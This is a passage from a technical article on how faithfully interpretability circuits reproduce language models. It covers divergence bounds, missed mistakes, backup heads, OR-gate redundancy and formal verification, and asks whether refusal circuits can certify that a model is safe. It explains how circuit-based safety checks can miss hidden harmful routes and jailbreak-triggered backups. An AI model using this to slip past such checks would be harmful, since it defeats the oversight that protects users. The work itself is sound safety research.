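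The total is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the earlier text that the model itself would have written. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of 100 tokens has a total divergence of 1 nat. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on how much the two probabilities of a harmful response can differ:

$$|h_M(x)-h_C(x)|\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}}=\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71.$$

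The real difference may be much smaller than this limit, but it can also come close. A model that is harmful on 90% of runs and a circuit that is harmful on 24% can have a total divergence of only 0.99 nats. This could happen if the model begins with "Sure" 90% of the time, the circuit does so 24% of the time, and they agree perfectly from then on. Over 100 tokens, the average divergence per token would be below 0.01 nats.

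The chain rule works only for text that the model would write. A researcher who measures the divergence along ready-made refusals learns nothing about how the model and the circuit differ after a response begins with "Sure", so adding up the divergence at each token doesn't give the total divergence between them.

Pinsker's inequality is also too loose to be much use for rare harm. To guarantee that the two probabilities differ by at most 0.001, we would need a total divergence of at most 0.000002 nats. If we already know that the circuit is harmful at most once in a million runs, the first calculation allows a larger divergence. A total below 0.0059 nats then proves that the model is harmful less than once in 1,000 runs. Over 100 tokens, that requires an average below 0.000059 nats per token.

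### Circuits that leave out the model's mistakes

The calculations show only what an average could hide, but *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar in real circuits. It divided test prompts by whether the full model answered correctly, then counted how often the circuit chose the same answer as the model in each group. When the model was wrong, the circuit had to give the same wrong answer to count as agreeing.

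On indirect objects, where GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on fewer than 1% of prompts, the results with average activations as replacement values were:

| Circuit | Normalised score | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand (Wang and colleagues) | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
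| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The circuit found by hand has a nearly perfect score, but on most of the prompts that the model gets wrong, it gives the right name. Overall agreement hides this because the mistakes are so rare. One of the test sets had 225 of them in 26,000 prompts. With that proportion, the rates in the table give an overall agreement of

$$\frac{25{,}775\times 0.995+225\times 0.152}{26{,}000}\approx 98.8\%.$$

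A rule that always gave the correct name would agree with the model on 99.1% of the prompts and reproduce none of its mistakes.

The three automatic searches looked for circuits that matched the model's predictions, right or wrong. But the model answered only 135 of the 13,000 prompts available for the search incorrectly, so a circuit could score well without reproducing those mistakes. Giving the mistakes half the total weight in an ACDC search raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

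The rarity of mistakes can't fully explain why circuits fail to reproduce them. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2 2B got 38% of the search prompts wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its mistakes.

### Close calls and settings without a gap

A less worrying explanation is that models often make mistakes on close calls, where the top two answers have almost equal logits. Any small disturbance can change which answer wins, so an approximate circuit would fail to reproduce many mistakes even if it weren't missing any particular mechanism. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each mistake with a correct answer that the model had chosen by the same margin, to within 0.1 logits.

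On the indirect-object task, the gap remained for all four circuits and all three kinds of replacement value. With averages as the replacement values, the circuit found by hand matched 94.9% of the close correct answers but only 14.8% of the paired mistakes. A random disturbance would have changed close calls in both directions, so this circuit is biased towards the right name. The gap shrank more for EAP-IG, which matched 81.9% of the correct answers and 42.4% of the mistakes.

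Close calls explained much more of the gap on the science questions. A circuit with 2% of the edges of Llama-3.1 8B matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers on ARC-Challenge and 54.9% of its mistakes. But it matched only 46.7% of the correct answers that were equally close calls, so it was no worse on mistakes than on other close calls. On the easier ARC-Easy questions, circuits for Gemma-2 still had gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points at three sizes after this comparison. For subtraction, only 20 of the 56 mistakes could be paired with an equally close correct answer, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

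In a few settings, the circuit agreed with the model about as often on mistakes as on correct answers, but a small gap between the two rates is good news only if both are high. The EAP-IG circuit for completing the documentation of a Python function matched 65.6% of correct answers and 69.4% of mistakes with averages, and 66.3% of both with values from other prompts. It would still be a poor stand-in for the model because they disagree on about a third of all prompts. For a circuit that researchers had found by hand for the same task, switching from averages to values from other prompts cut the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 points, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

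A circuit can disagree with the model because it lacks a mechanism or because the model was close to the boundary between refusing and complying. The difference matters a great deal for explaining the model but less for judging its safety, because a circuit that refuses a request the model narrowly complies with still gives false reassurance.

### Putting the missing heads back

A circuit can capture most of the mistakes on indirect objects. Zhang and colleagues started with the circuit found by hand and searched for attention heads to add at particular positions in the sentence. They chose 63 additions from 3,574 candidates and tested the result on the 26,000 prompts mentioned above, which they had not used in the search. Agreement on mistakes rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

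Two comparisons suggest that these particular heads matter. Random additions with the same structure reached at most 41.3% agreement on mistakes, with a median of 29.3%. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name until it had lost as many correct answers as the extended circuit gave 20.4% agreement on mistakes.

The improvement barely changed overall agreement. The extended circuit reproduced 137 more mistakes but lost 106 correct answers, so agreement on these prompts rose from 98.6% to 98.7%.

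Some of the added heads carry information about the object that changes hands, which the usual account of the task treats as irrelevant. For each of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes, the researchers replaced what the added heads had read from the object with what they would have read from the word "snack". The circuit went back to the correct name in 107 cases. The object seems to affect how the circuit suppresses the repeated name, but the researchers don't know which feature of the object is responsible.

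The repair may reduce agreement on correct answers slightly more than the first test suggested. On another 5,200 prompts, that agreement fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the half point the researchers had planned to allow. They also studied only one circuit in this detail, so other circuits may be harder to repair.

### How far a harmful answer resembles a mistake

If a model should refuse harmful requests, then answering one is a mistake in the same sense, and at least some refusal circuits show an extreme form of the same gap. The circuit that Yu and colleagues extracted from Llama-3-8B refused every prompt in their test, so it agreed with the model on 100% of the prompts that the model refused and on 0% of the others.

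The resemblance is weaker in other respects. A circuit can give the right warning without reproducing the model's exact harmful answer, as long as its own answer is also harmful. Zhang and colleagues suggest also reporting how often the circuit gives any wrong answer when the model is wrong, which is closer to what a harm predicate requires. The two measures are the same for indirect objects because there are only two names to choose from.

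The mistakes on indirect objects also involve a single token in an ordinary sentence, whereas a successful jailbreak might make a model comply confidently for hundreds of tokens. Such a large disagreement would be easy to see in the KL divergence if the test prompts included the jailbreak.

For these reasons, we can't assume that refusal circuits would miss the same share of harmful answers as these circuits missed mistakes. The method of testing does carry over, and it suits rare harm well. Let m be the share of the model's harmful prompts on which the circuit is safe. The circuit is harmful on all the rest, so $p_C\ge(1-m)\,p_M$, and therefore

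$$p_M\le\frac{p_C}{1-m}.$$

Suppose we have 100 prompts on which the model is harmful, and the circuit is harmful on all of them. With 95% confidence, m is at most about 3%, so the model's rate of harm is at most 1.03 times the circuit's, however rare harm is. If the circuit were harmful on only 15.2% of those prompts, the model's rate could be 6.6 times the circuit's. The 100 prompts must be a random sample of all the prompts in D on which the model is harmful, which is difficult to get because these include kinds of prompt that nobody has discovered.

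### The worst prompts in a sample

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had already looked beyond the average, examining the prompts on which three published circuits did worst. For each task, the researchers paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence for all million pairs. They also tested a million more closely matched pairs, as in the original studies. In the indirect-object task, the matched prompts share the same place and object.

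| Circuit | Pairs | Mean (nats) | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Indirect objects | all combinations | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Python documentation | all combinations | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Year spans | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Year spans | all combinations | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

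A mean of 0.000059 nats per token would be low enough to prove that the model is harmful in fewer than one in 1,000 runs. The best mean in the table, 0.08 nats on a single token, is more than 1,000 times as large.

On the indirect-object task with matched pairs, the largest divergence was about 15 standard deviations above the mean, but the worst prompts look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model correctly predicts "Stephen" as the next word, while the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". Kisses and necklaces came up often among the worst prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that some components outside the circuit become active only for romantic objects. The later finding that omitted heads carry information about the object is consistent with this, but it doesn't confirm that any components respond only to romantic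 objects.

Some of the failures came from the replacement values. In the documentation task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which had an argument called "file". The circuit answered "file" in all seven, although the word wasn't in any of the ordinary prompts.

A sample also gives an upper limit on the divergence for most prompts. To bound the true p-th percentile $x_p$ from n independent samples, sort them and take the value at position $\lceil(p+\delta)n\rceil$, where δ is a small safety margin. Call this value $\hat{x}_p$. It is too low only if at least that many samples fall below the true percentile, so

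$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p\ge x_p)=F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil(p+\delta)n\rceil-1;\;n,\;p\big),$$

where $F_{\text{Binom}}$ is the probability of at most that many successes in n trials that each succeed with probability p. With a margin of half a percentage point, 1,049 samples are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with a margin of 0.05 points and 99.9% confidence takes 31,236.

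These bounds hold for any distribution, but they don't limit the divergence on prompts above the chosen percentile. Even if the bound is the largest value among 1,000 independent samples, up to 0.3% of prompts could still exceed it at 95% confidence, for the same reason as with a clean sample of 1,000 verdicts. The million pairs provide less evidence than a million independent samples would, because they reuse the same 1,000 ordinary prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 independent samples, which gives 93% confidence for the 99th percentile.

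The prompts with the largest divergence may not be the ones that matter for safety, either. In the ten worst combinations for year spans, the divergence was above 5 nats, but the circuit's most likely answer always matched the model's. The harmful difference in the first calculation was only 0.0059 nats, so ranking prompts by KL divergence could put that prompt near the bottom. A worst-case test for safety should rank prompts by how much the probability of harm differs between the circuit and the model.

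Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue against reading much into extreme normalised scores on single prompts. On one prompt about subject–verb agreement, a circuit with 31 edges missed a perfect score by 0.27, and some larger circuits missed it by about 80. Such extreme scores mostly occurred on prompts where the full model barely preferred one answer, which can inflate any score of this kind. The actual gap between circuit and model tended to be larger when the model had a strong preference. Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation is largely benign and recommend more leniency on prompts where the model's preference is weak.

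That advice is reasonable for checking whether a circuit contains the important edges, but bad for checking refusals. When the model only slightly prefers refusing to complying, a small error in the circuit can make it comply where the model refuses, so these prompts need more care.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A score such as 0.59 nats is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces five statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits. The two circuits in small networks compiled with Tracr met the ideal requirements. The other four, which researchers had discovered in trained models, were the circuits for indirect objects, year spans, Python documentation and induction (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text).

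| Test | What a good circuit should do | Results for the four discovered circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | outscore the full model on about half of the prompts | all four failed |
| Independence | leave a complement whose scores are unrelated to the model's | only induction passed |
| Minimality | contain no edge that matters as little as a randomly added one | induction and Python documentation passed |
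| Sufficiency | match the model better than random circuits do | all four beat much larger random circuits |
| Partial necessity | do more damage when removed than a random circuit does | all four passed against circuits drawn from the complement, and three against circuits drawn from the whole model |

The circuit for indirect objects did better than the full model on 24% of prompts, and the other three did so on 3% to 10%, so all four usually do worse at their tasks than the models they came from. In the minimality test, about half of the edges in the circuit for year spans could be removed without making it less faithful.

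A circuit could pass the equivalence test without agreeing with its model, for example by being far too cautious on half of the prompts and far too permissive on the other half. The test also starts from the assumption that the two are equivalent unless the evidence shows otherwise, so a circuit is more likely to pass if there are only a few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the test misses a real difference. A safety argument should instead start from the assumption that the circuit misses harm too often, until the evidence rules this out. For example, 1,000 prompts without a disagreement rule out disagreement rates above 0.3%.

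The sufficiency test compares average faithfulness, so it can't detect rare disagreements. Beating random circuits is also weaker evidence when a search has already picked the best of many candidates. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) addresses this by repeating the entire selection procedure under the assumption that the labels within each pair of examples are interchangeable. The real result counts as significant only if it is unusual compared with the results of those repeats. According to the paper, even a significant result doesn't show that the selected components are minimal or unique.

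Other recent work offers guarantees instead of significance tests. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit stays stable under limited changes to the dataset used to find it. But a stable circuit can still omit a component that never mattered on any version of the dataset. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves a limit on how much a circuit can differ from the model across a whole region of inputs, which is much closer to what a safety property requires.

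### Finding prompts on which the model does harm

Without a proof, the most informative test of a circuit uses prompts on which the model is harmful, and these can be hard to collect. If a model responds harmfully to a prompt once in 10,000 runs, 500 runs have only a 5% chance of producing a single example. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate probabilities this small from 500 samples. It first makes an unsafe version of the model, U, by altering its activations, then samples responses from U and corrects for the change:

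$$h_M(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim U}\left[\mathbf{1}\{y\text{ is harmful}\}\,\frac{M(y\mid x)}{U(y\mid x)}\right].$$

If U gives a certain harmful response 2,000 times as often as the original model does, each occurrence counts as 1/2,000.

A researcher could reuse the paper's samples to test a circuit, although the paper isn't about circuits. Replacing M with C in the formula gives the circuit's probability of harm on the same prompt, so the same 500 responses would provide estimates for both M and C. The estimate for C could be unreliable if the circuit's harmful responses differed from the ones that U tends to generate.

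To estimate the risk from prompts outside the test set, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* measures how the highest probabilities of harm grow as the test set gets larger, and extrapolates from 1,000 queries to 100,000. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test set. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models use extreme amounts of computing resources, and its results also varied substantially between prompt distributions. Both methods work on the full model, so a developer who only wants to know how often it does harm doesn't need a circuit.

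## Redundant routes to the same behaviour

A circuit can also give false reassurance when the model has a second way of doing harm. This version of the permission program has two ways to grant permission.

```
1  read(mode, user)
2  allow = 0
3  if mode == 7 then
4      allow = 1
5  if user == 0 then
6      allow = 1
7  print(allow)
```

The static slice for `allow` at line 7 is the whole program, because every line may affect what line 7 prints. Suppose we instead delete lines and rerun two tests, as in observation-based slicing. The program prints 1 in the first test, with mode 7 and user 0, and 0 in the second, with mode 3 and user 5. We can delete lines 5 and 6, because mode 7 is enough to grant permission in the first test. But for mode 3 and user 0, the reduced program prints 0 instead of the original's 1.

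We can use the reduced program to explain how permission can be granted, because one route is enough for that. Showing that permission can never be granted requires checking every route. If we deleted line 4 from both programs, the reduced one would never grant permission, but the original would still grant it to user 0.

When two parts of a network do the same job on the prompts used to search for a circuit, the smallest circuit that matches the model contains only one of them. The circuit can then make the model look safer than it is if the missing part is a second route to a harmful answer, or less safe than it is if the missing part is a second route to refusal.

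### Completeness

To detect missing routes, Wang and colleagues proposed damaging the circuit and the model in the same way and checking that they still match. Let F be the average logit difference between the correct and the incorrect name. A circuit C is complete if, for every set K of its components, the incompleteness score

$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

is small. Here $C\setminus K$ is the circuit with K ablated as well as the complement, and $M\setminus K$ is the full model with only K ablated. When K is empty, the score is just the ordinary gap between circuit and model.

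Suppose a model has two separate routes and produces a logit difference of 3 whether it uses one or both. A circuit with only the first route matches the model exactly. But if K is the whole first route, removing it from both drops the circuit to 0 while the model stays at 3, so the incompleteness score is 3.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tested their indirect-object circuit with random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets from a greedy search that added one component at a time to maximize the score. The random sets and whole classes had only small scores, but the greedy search's sets had scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. Most of the greedy search's sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't explain what they had in common.

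A simpler circuit that left out two classes of heads had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit, so it looked better by the usual measure. But removing random sets of heads, or whole classes, from both the simpler circuit and the model was enough to show that the circuit was incomplete. When a greedy search chose the heads to remove, the two circuits did about equally badly.

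Completeness still depends on the prompts. If none of them contains the trigger, the circuit {u} in the two-unit refusal network passes the test, because unit v does nothing on those prompts with or without u.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered one kind of redundancy by accident. Three heads, which they called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. The researchers expected the behaviour to collapse when they ablated all three, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They called the eight with the most direct influence on the output after the ablation backup name movers. Four of these closely resembled the main heads, and the other four behaved in more varied ways before the ablation, such as copying both names equally.

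One guess is that this redundancy comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to cope without them. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer can make another compensate even in models trained without dropout.

An example shows why backups are hard to find. Suppose a main component outputs a = 1, a backup outputs ReLU(1 − a), and the model adds the two. Normally the backup outputs 0 and the total is 1. If we remove the main component, a becomes 0, so the backup outputs 1 and the total is still 1. If we remove only the backup, nothing changes. Removing components one at a time would make both seem unimportant, although removing both reduces the total to 0.

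Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a completely inactive backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the undamaged model. They consider its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it. They therefore measure each candidate twice, once with the main components S in place and once without them. If $z_A$ stands for the logits after ablating a set A, the score for a candidate u is

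$$\mathcal{E}\big(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing-z_{\{u\}}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much a change in the logits alters the predictions. In the example, removing the backup changes the total by 0 while the main component is present and by 1 once it is gone. For an irrelevant component, both changes are 0.

On the indirect-object task, Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three name mover heads reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Their score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the undamaged model.

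They then checked whether the top eight heads completed the circuit, using a narrower version of the completeness test in which K is always the three name movers. The incompleteness score was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.30 for the documented circuit and 0.24 with the eight chosen heads added. Adding the heads with the largest effects after the ablation instead gave a lower score, 0.18. But removing those heads disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text much more, so a low score doesn't show that the added heads are the actual backups.

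The method also needs someone to supply the main components, which is difficult if nobody knows how the model produces the harm. The evidence from other settings is weaker. In 12 tests covering four mechanisms, the scores agreed with a separate measure of compensation in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. On eight models other than GPT-2, adding heads chosen this way improved the circuit more than adding random heads did, but in three of the eight, the chosen heads did no better than the next-best heads of the same type.

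A backup that activates only after an ablation can affect an unedited model only if some prompt suppresses the main components in a similar way. That is a reasonable worry about jailbreaks, since an attacker may be looking for such a prompt. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* that some features matter to refusal even though they are inactive in the ordinary run. Backups are a more immediate problem for someone editing the model, because removing the main route to a harmful behaviour may activate another.

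### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, trace incomplete circuits to the way components combine their inputs. They distinguish three types of combination, called gates, and build a toy network for each. In all three networks, two attention heads $A_1$ and $A_2$ feed a component B. Where x is the sum of the heads' outputs, B computes ReLU(x − 1) for an AND gate, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for an OR gate and ReLU(x) for an ADDER gate. Both heads output 1, except in the ADDER gate, where $A_2$ outputs 1.5.

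| $A_1$ | $A_2$ | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| removed | removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| present | removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| removed | present | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| present | present | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

An OR gate is redundant because either input alone can produce its output. Preventing that output requires disabling a blocking set, a set of components that together shut off every route to it. Shutting off one input is enough to block an AND gate.

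Researchers can look for the inputs to a gate in two ways. Noising starts from an ordinary run, the bottom row of the table, and removes one signal at a time. Denoising starts from a corrupted run, the top row, and restores one signal at a time. In both cases a signal counts as important if the output changes.

| Gate | Noising: remove one signal | Denoising: restore one signal |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0, finds both inputs | 0 → 0, misses both |
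| OR | 1 → 1, misses both | 0 → 1, finds both inputs |
| ADDER | 2.5 → 1.5 or 1, finds both inputs | 0 → 1 or 1.5, finds both inputs |

Most search methods use noising, which misses OR gates, though how much they miss depends on the method. ACDC permanently deletes edges as it searches. It removes the first input to an OR gate because the output doesn't change, then keeps the second because the gate now depends on it. The search order therefore determines which input it finds. Edge Pruning also tends to keep only one input, and which one depends on the starting values of its switches.

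Edge attribution patching finds neither input to an OR gate when both are present, because the gradients it uses are zero. At x = 2, a small change in x leaves 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 1. A static slicer would keep both inputs to all three gates.

Chen and colleagues propose running both a noising search and a denoising search. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. This sorting works only if the two searches are about equally strict. If one keeps many more edges than the other, some of its extra ADDER edges will look like AND or OR edges, so they had both searches keep the same number of edges.

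They tested the idea on three tasks in GPT-2 small, using ACDC, edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning to find circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. As expected, removing one edge from a supposed OR gate had little effect on the output, while removing one edge from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. On the indirect-object task, the OR gates that ACDC found almost always combined heads that do the same job, which fits the idea that the heads back each other up. The AND gates usually combined heads with different jobs.

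Removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged the model's performance more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone, which suggests that fewer working routes remained in the model. The combined search also varied less between runs. For indirect-object circuits with 1,000 edges, the average number of edges on which two runs disagreed fell by about 90 with Edge Pruning, 22 with ACDC and 5 with edge attribution patching.

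The combined circuits scored about the same on faithfulness as those found by noising alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show an advantage over existing methods. It is also a reason not to rely on faithfulness in a safety argument, because the score barely changes when a search finds a second route.

Denoising adds only routes that carry a signal on the chosen prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the combined search would still miss unit v in the two-unit refusal network.

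### How many circuits fit one behaviour

When either input to an OR gate is enough to produce a behaviour, at least two circuits reproduce it equally well. The number of possible circuits grows quickly with the number of such gates. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests are strict enough to leave only one explanation. They borrowed the term identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely.

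They used tiny networks so that they could count every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Of all its possible circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each that fitted their activations, or 45,543 in total.

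Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms that compute XOR from simpler gates and searched the network for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches under interchange interventions, including some for each algorithm. Starting from an algorithm therefore didn't single out one explanation of the network, since both algorithms passed the causal test.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but it stopped falling at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

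These are toy networks. A language model has to fit far more behaviour into its weights, which might leave less room for alternative routes. Méloux and colleagues accept that possibility but think someone would have to show that the problem goes away.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found alternative circuits in GPT-2 by searching for one circuit and then penalising the next search for reusing its edges. Two of the resulting circuits for the indirect-object task had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit scored the correct name above the incorrect one on every test prompt. The set of edges common to all the circuits kept shrinking over 20 searches. The researchers argue that these circuits differ from backup heads because they are part of the model's normal operation and don't depend on another component failing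 first.

The results make it doubtful that the two circuits are independent routes in the full model. With the first circuit removed, the rest of the model chose the correct name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing, even though it contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. If the circuits formed a true OR gate, the second would have kept working. The 96 shared edges may be essential, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the model is ablated. The search also favoured circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model fail. A circuit that works alone can therefore do the task, but the full model may not use it as a separate route.

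### Variation between discovery runs

Researchers rarely look for alternative circuits on purpose, but repeated searches often find different ones. For example, repeated SafeEvo searches found refusal circuits that overlapped by only 26%. Wu and colleagues distinguish between variation due to drawing a new sample of similar prompts and variation due to rewording the prompts.

Better estimates can reduce the first kind. EAP-IG multiplies an edge's average gradient by the total change in its activation. Wu and colleagues move from the corrupted prompt to the ordinary one in steps, multiply the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, and add the results. Suppose the gradient is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second, while the activation changes by 1 and then by 3. EAP-IG gives 1 × 4 = 4, although the output changed by only about 2, all during the first step. Their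 method gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2. Across four models and three tasks, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much with their method as with EAP-IG, and often more.

Rewording is harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that a circuit covering the whole task may be unattainable, because a task can be phrased in unlimited ways. The usual search would not reveal this problem because, as Rai and colleagues point out, it averages over all the prompts and can return only one circuit.

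Wu and colleagues also checked whether the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues avoid this. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the extra overlap may mean only that each neuron was used for more tasks.

Low overlap between circuits doesn't necessarily mean the model is doing something different. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D" and has to produce "D" when "A B C" appears again later. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different edges, so they looked specialised when judged by overlap alone.

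The researchers could not reliably detect any specialisation among the circuits. Edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and edges found only with common tokens helped with rare ones. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common tokens also made no reliable difference. To check their tests, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the tests correctly distinguished the two rules.

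This is good evidence that different circuits can reflect one mechanism, at least for copying. However, the smallest difference in accuracy the test could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Detecting harm on one prompt in 10,000 would require a far more sensitive test. Overlap also can't show what Wu and colleagues' two groups mean. That requires running each group's circuit on the other's prompts. When Rai and colleagues did this for their own tasks, many circuits failed to transfer.

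### When the choice of circuit is harmless

One reply is that it may not matter which circuit we find. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be useful without being unique, as long as it makes correct predictions. Program slicing supports this, because a program can have several smallest slices and any of them will do.

The same reasoning works for a safety property if every candidate circuit is harmful on every prompt where the model is, so that $B_M\subseteq B_C$ for each circuit. We could then check any one of them, and if it is safe, so is the model. This holds even if the circuits have no edges in common, give different explanations of how the model reaches its answer, and differ in which harmless prompts trigger false alarms.

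This is hard to establish for circuits that researchers have compared only on a sample of prompts. Another exhaustive search, on an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons, left two subcircuits that could not be told apart by their outputs. Both matched the network on the four standard inputs, and neither was clearly better when the inputs were noisy or ten times larger. When the same kind of network was trained on inputs without noise, its two best subcircuits still gave the right answers on the four standard inputs but behaved very differently on others. The choice between them is harmless if D contains only those four inputs, but if D is larger, at least one of them may be wrong.

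Agreement among circuits is not enough, because they may all have the same gap. If the search prompts don't include the trigger, we could repeat the search on the two-unit network 100 times and get {u} every time. Disagreement is more informative, because when two circuits give different verdicts on a prompt, at least one verdict is wrong for the full model. That prompt is therefore worth running on the full model. Drori's circuits for choosing a pronoun disagreed on prompts with two people of the same gender.

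We might also accept circuits that each miss some harm, provided that together they miss none. With k circuits, the condition is

$$B_M\subseteq B_{C_1}\cup B_{C_2}\cup\dots\cup B_{C_k}.$$

If it holds and every circuit is safe on all of D, the model is safe too. This suits a model with several routes to harm, any one of which is enough, because we can run a separate circuit for each route and avoid the problems of joining them.

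Checking circuits that each contain only one route fails when the routes' effects add up. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once its score for complying reaches 1, and two routes each add 0.6 on a certain prompt. A circuit with either route alone scores 0.6 and refuses, while the full model scores 1.2 and complies. Testing more circuits that each contain only one of these routes would not reveal the harmful answer.

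## Circuits with proved guarantees

Testing compares a circuit with its model only on the inputs someone tries, while a slicer's guarantee covers every input on which the program halts. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan get closer to that kind of guarantee for circuits. They use a verifier, a program that proves facts about neural networks, to find circuits that match the full model on every input in a continuous region. Their networks are small vision models, but a safety argument about untested prompts would need the same kind of proof.

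### Matching the model across a region

Take an image x and consider every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most e. If e is small, all these images look the same to a person, but there are infinitely many of them. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit input-robust if

$$|C(z)-M(z)|\le d\quad\text{for every } z \text{ in the region}.$$

Here M(z) and C(z) are output scores, not complete responses, and d is a tolerance the researcher chooses in advance. The region can also combine the neighbourhoods of several images.

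Input-robustness is defined for fixed replacement values in the complement, normally zeros. A circuit's output can change with those values, so Hadad and colleagues also define a patching-robust circuit. The circuit's score on x must stay within d of the model's for every set of replacement values that the full model produces on some input in the region.

The two-unit refusal network has units $u=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $v=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, and it refuses when $u-2v$ is above 0. Suppose the circuit is {u}, the input is a harmful request without the trigger, (1, 0), and each coordinate may change by up to 0.1. Then $x_1+x_2-1$ is at most 0.2, so $v$ lies between 0 and 0.2. With $v$ patched to any value in this range, the circuit's score on the request, $1-2v$, lies between 0.6 and 1. The model's score is 1, so the circuit is patching-robust with a tolerance of 0.4. An adversary who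 could set $v$ to 1 would make the circuit answer the request, but no input in this region produces that value.

The region has to be large enough for the replacement values to remove information. If we also remove u from the circuit, both units get their values from the same nearby input, and the score lies between 0.7 and 1.1. The empty circuit therefore passes with a tolerance of 0.3, because the replacement values come from requests that are almost as harmful as the original. Hadad and colleagues once found an empty circuit in their experiments and excluded it from the results. Isolating a refusal circuit would require a region that also includes harmless requests.

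### Checking two networks at once

A verifier takes a network, a condition on its input and a description of unsafe outputs. It finds an input that meets the condition and gives an unsafe output, proves that no such input exists, or runs out of time.

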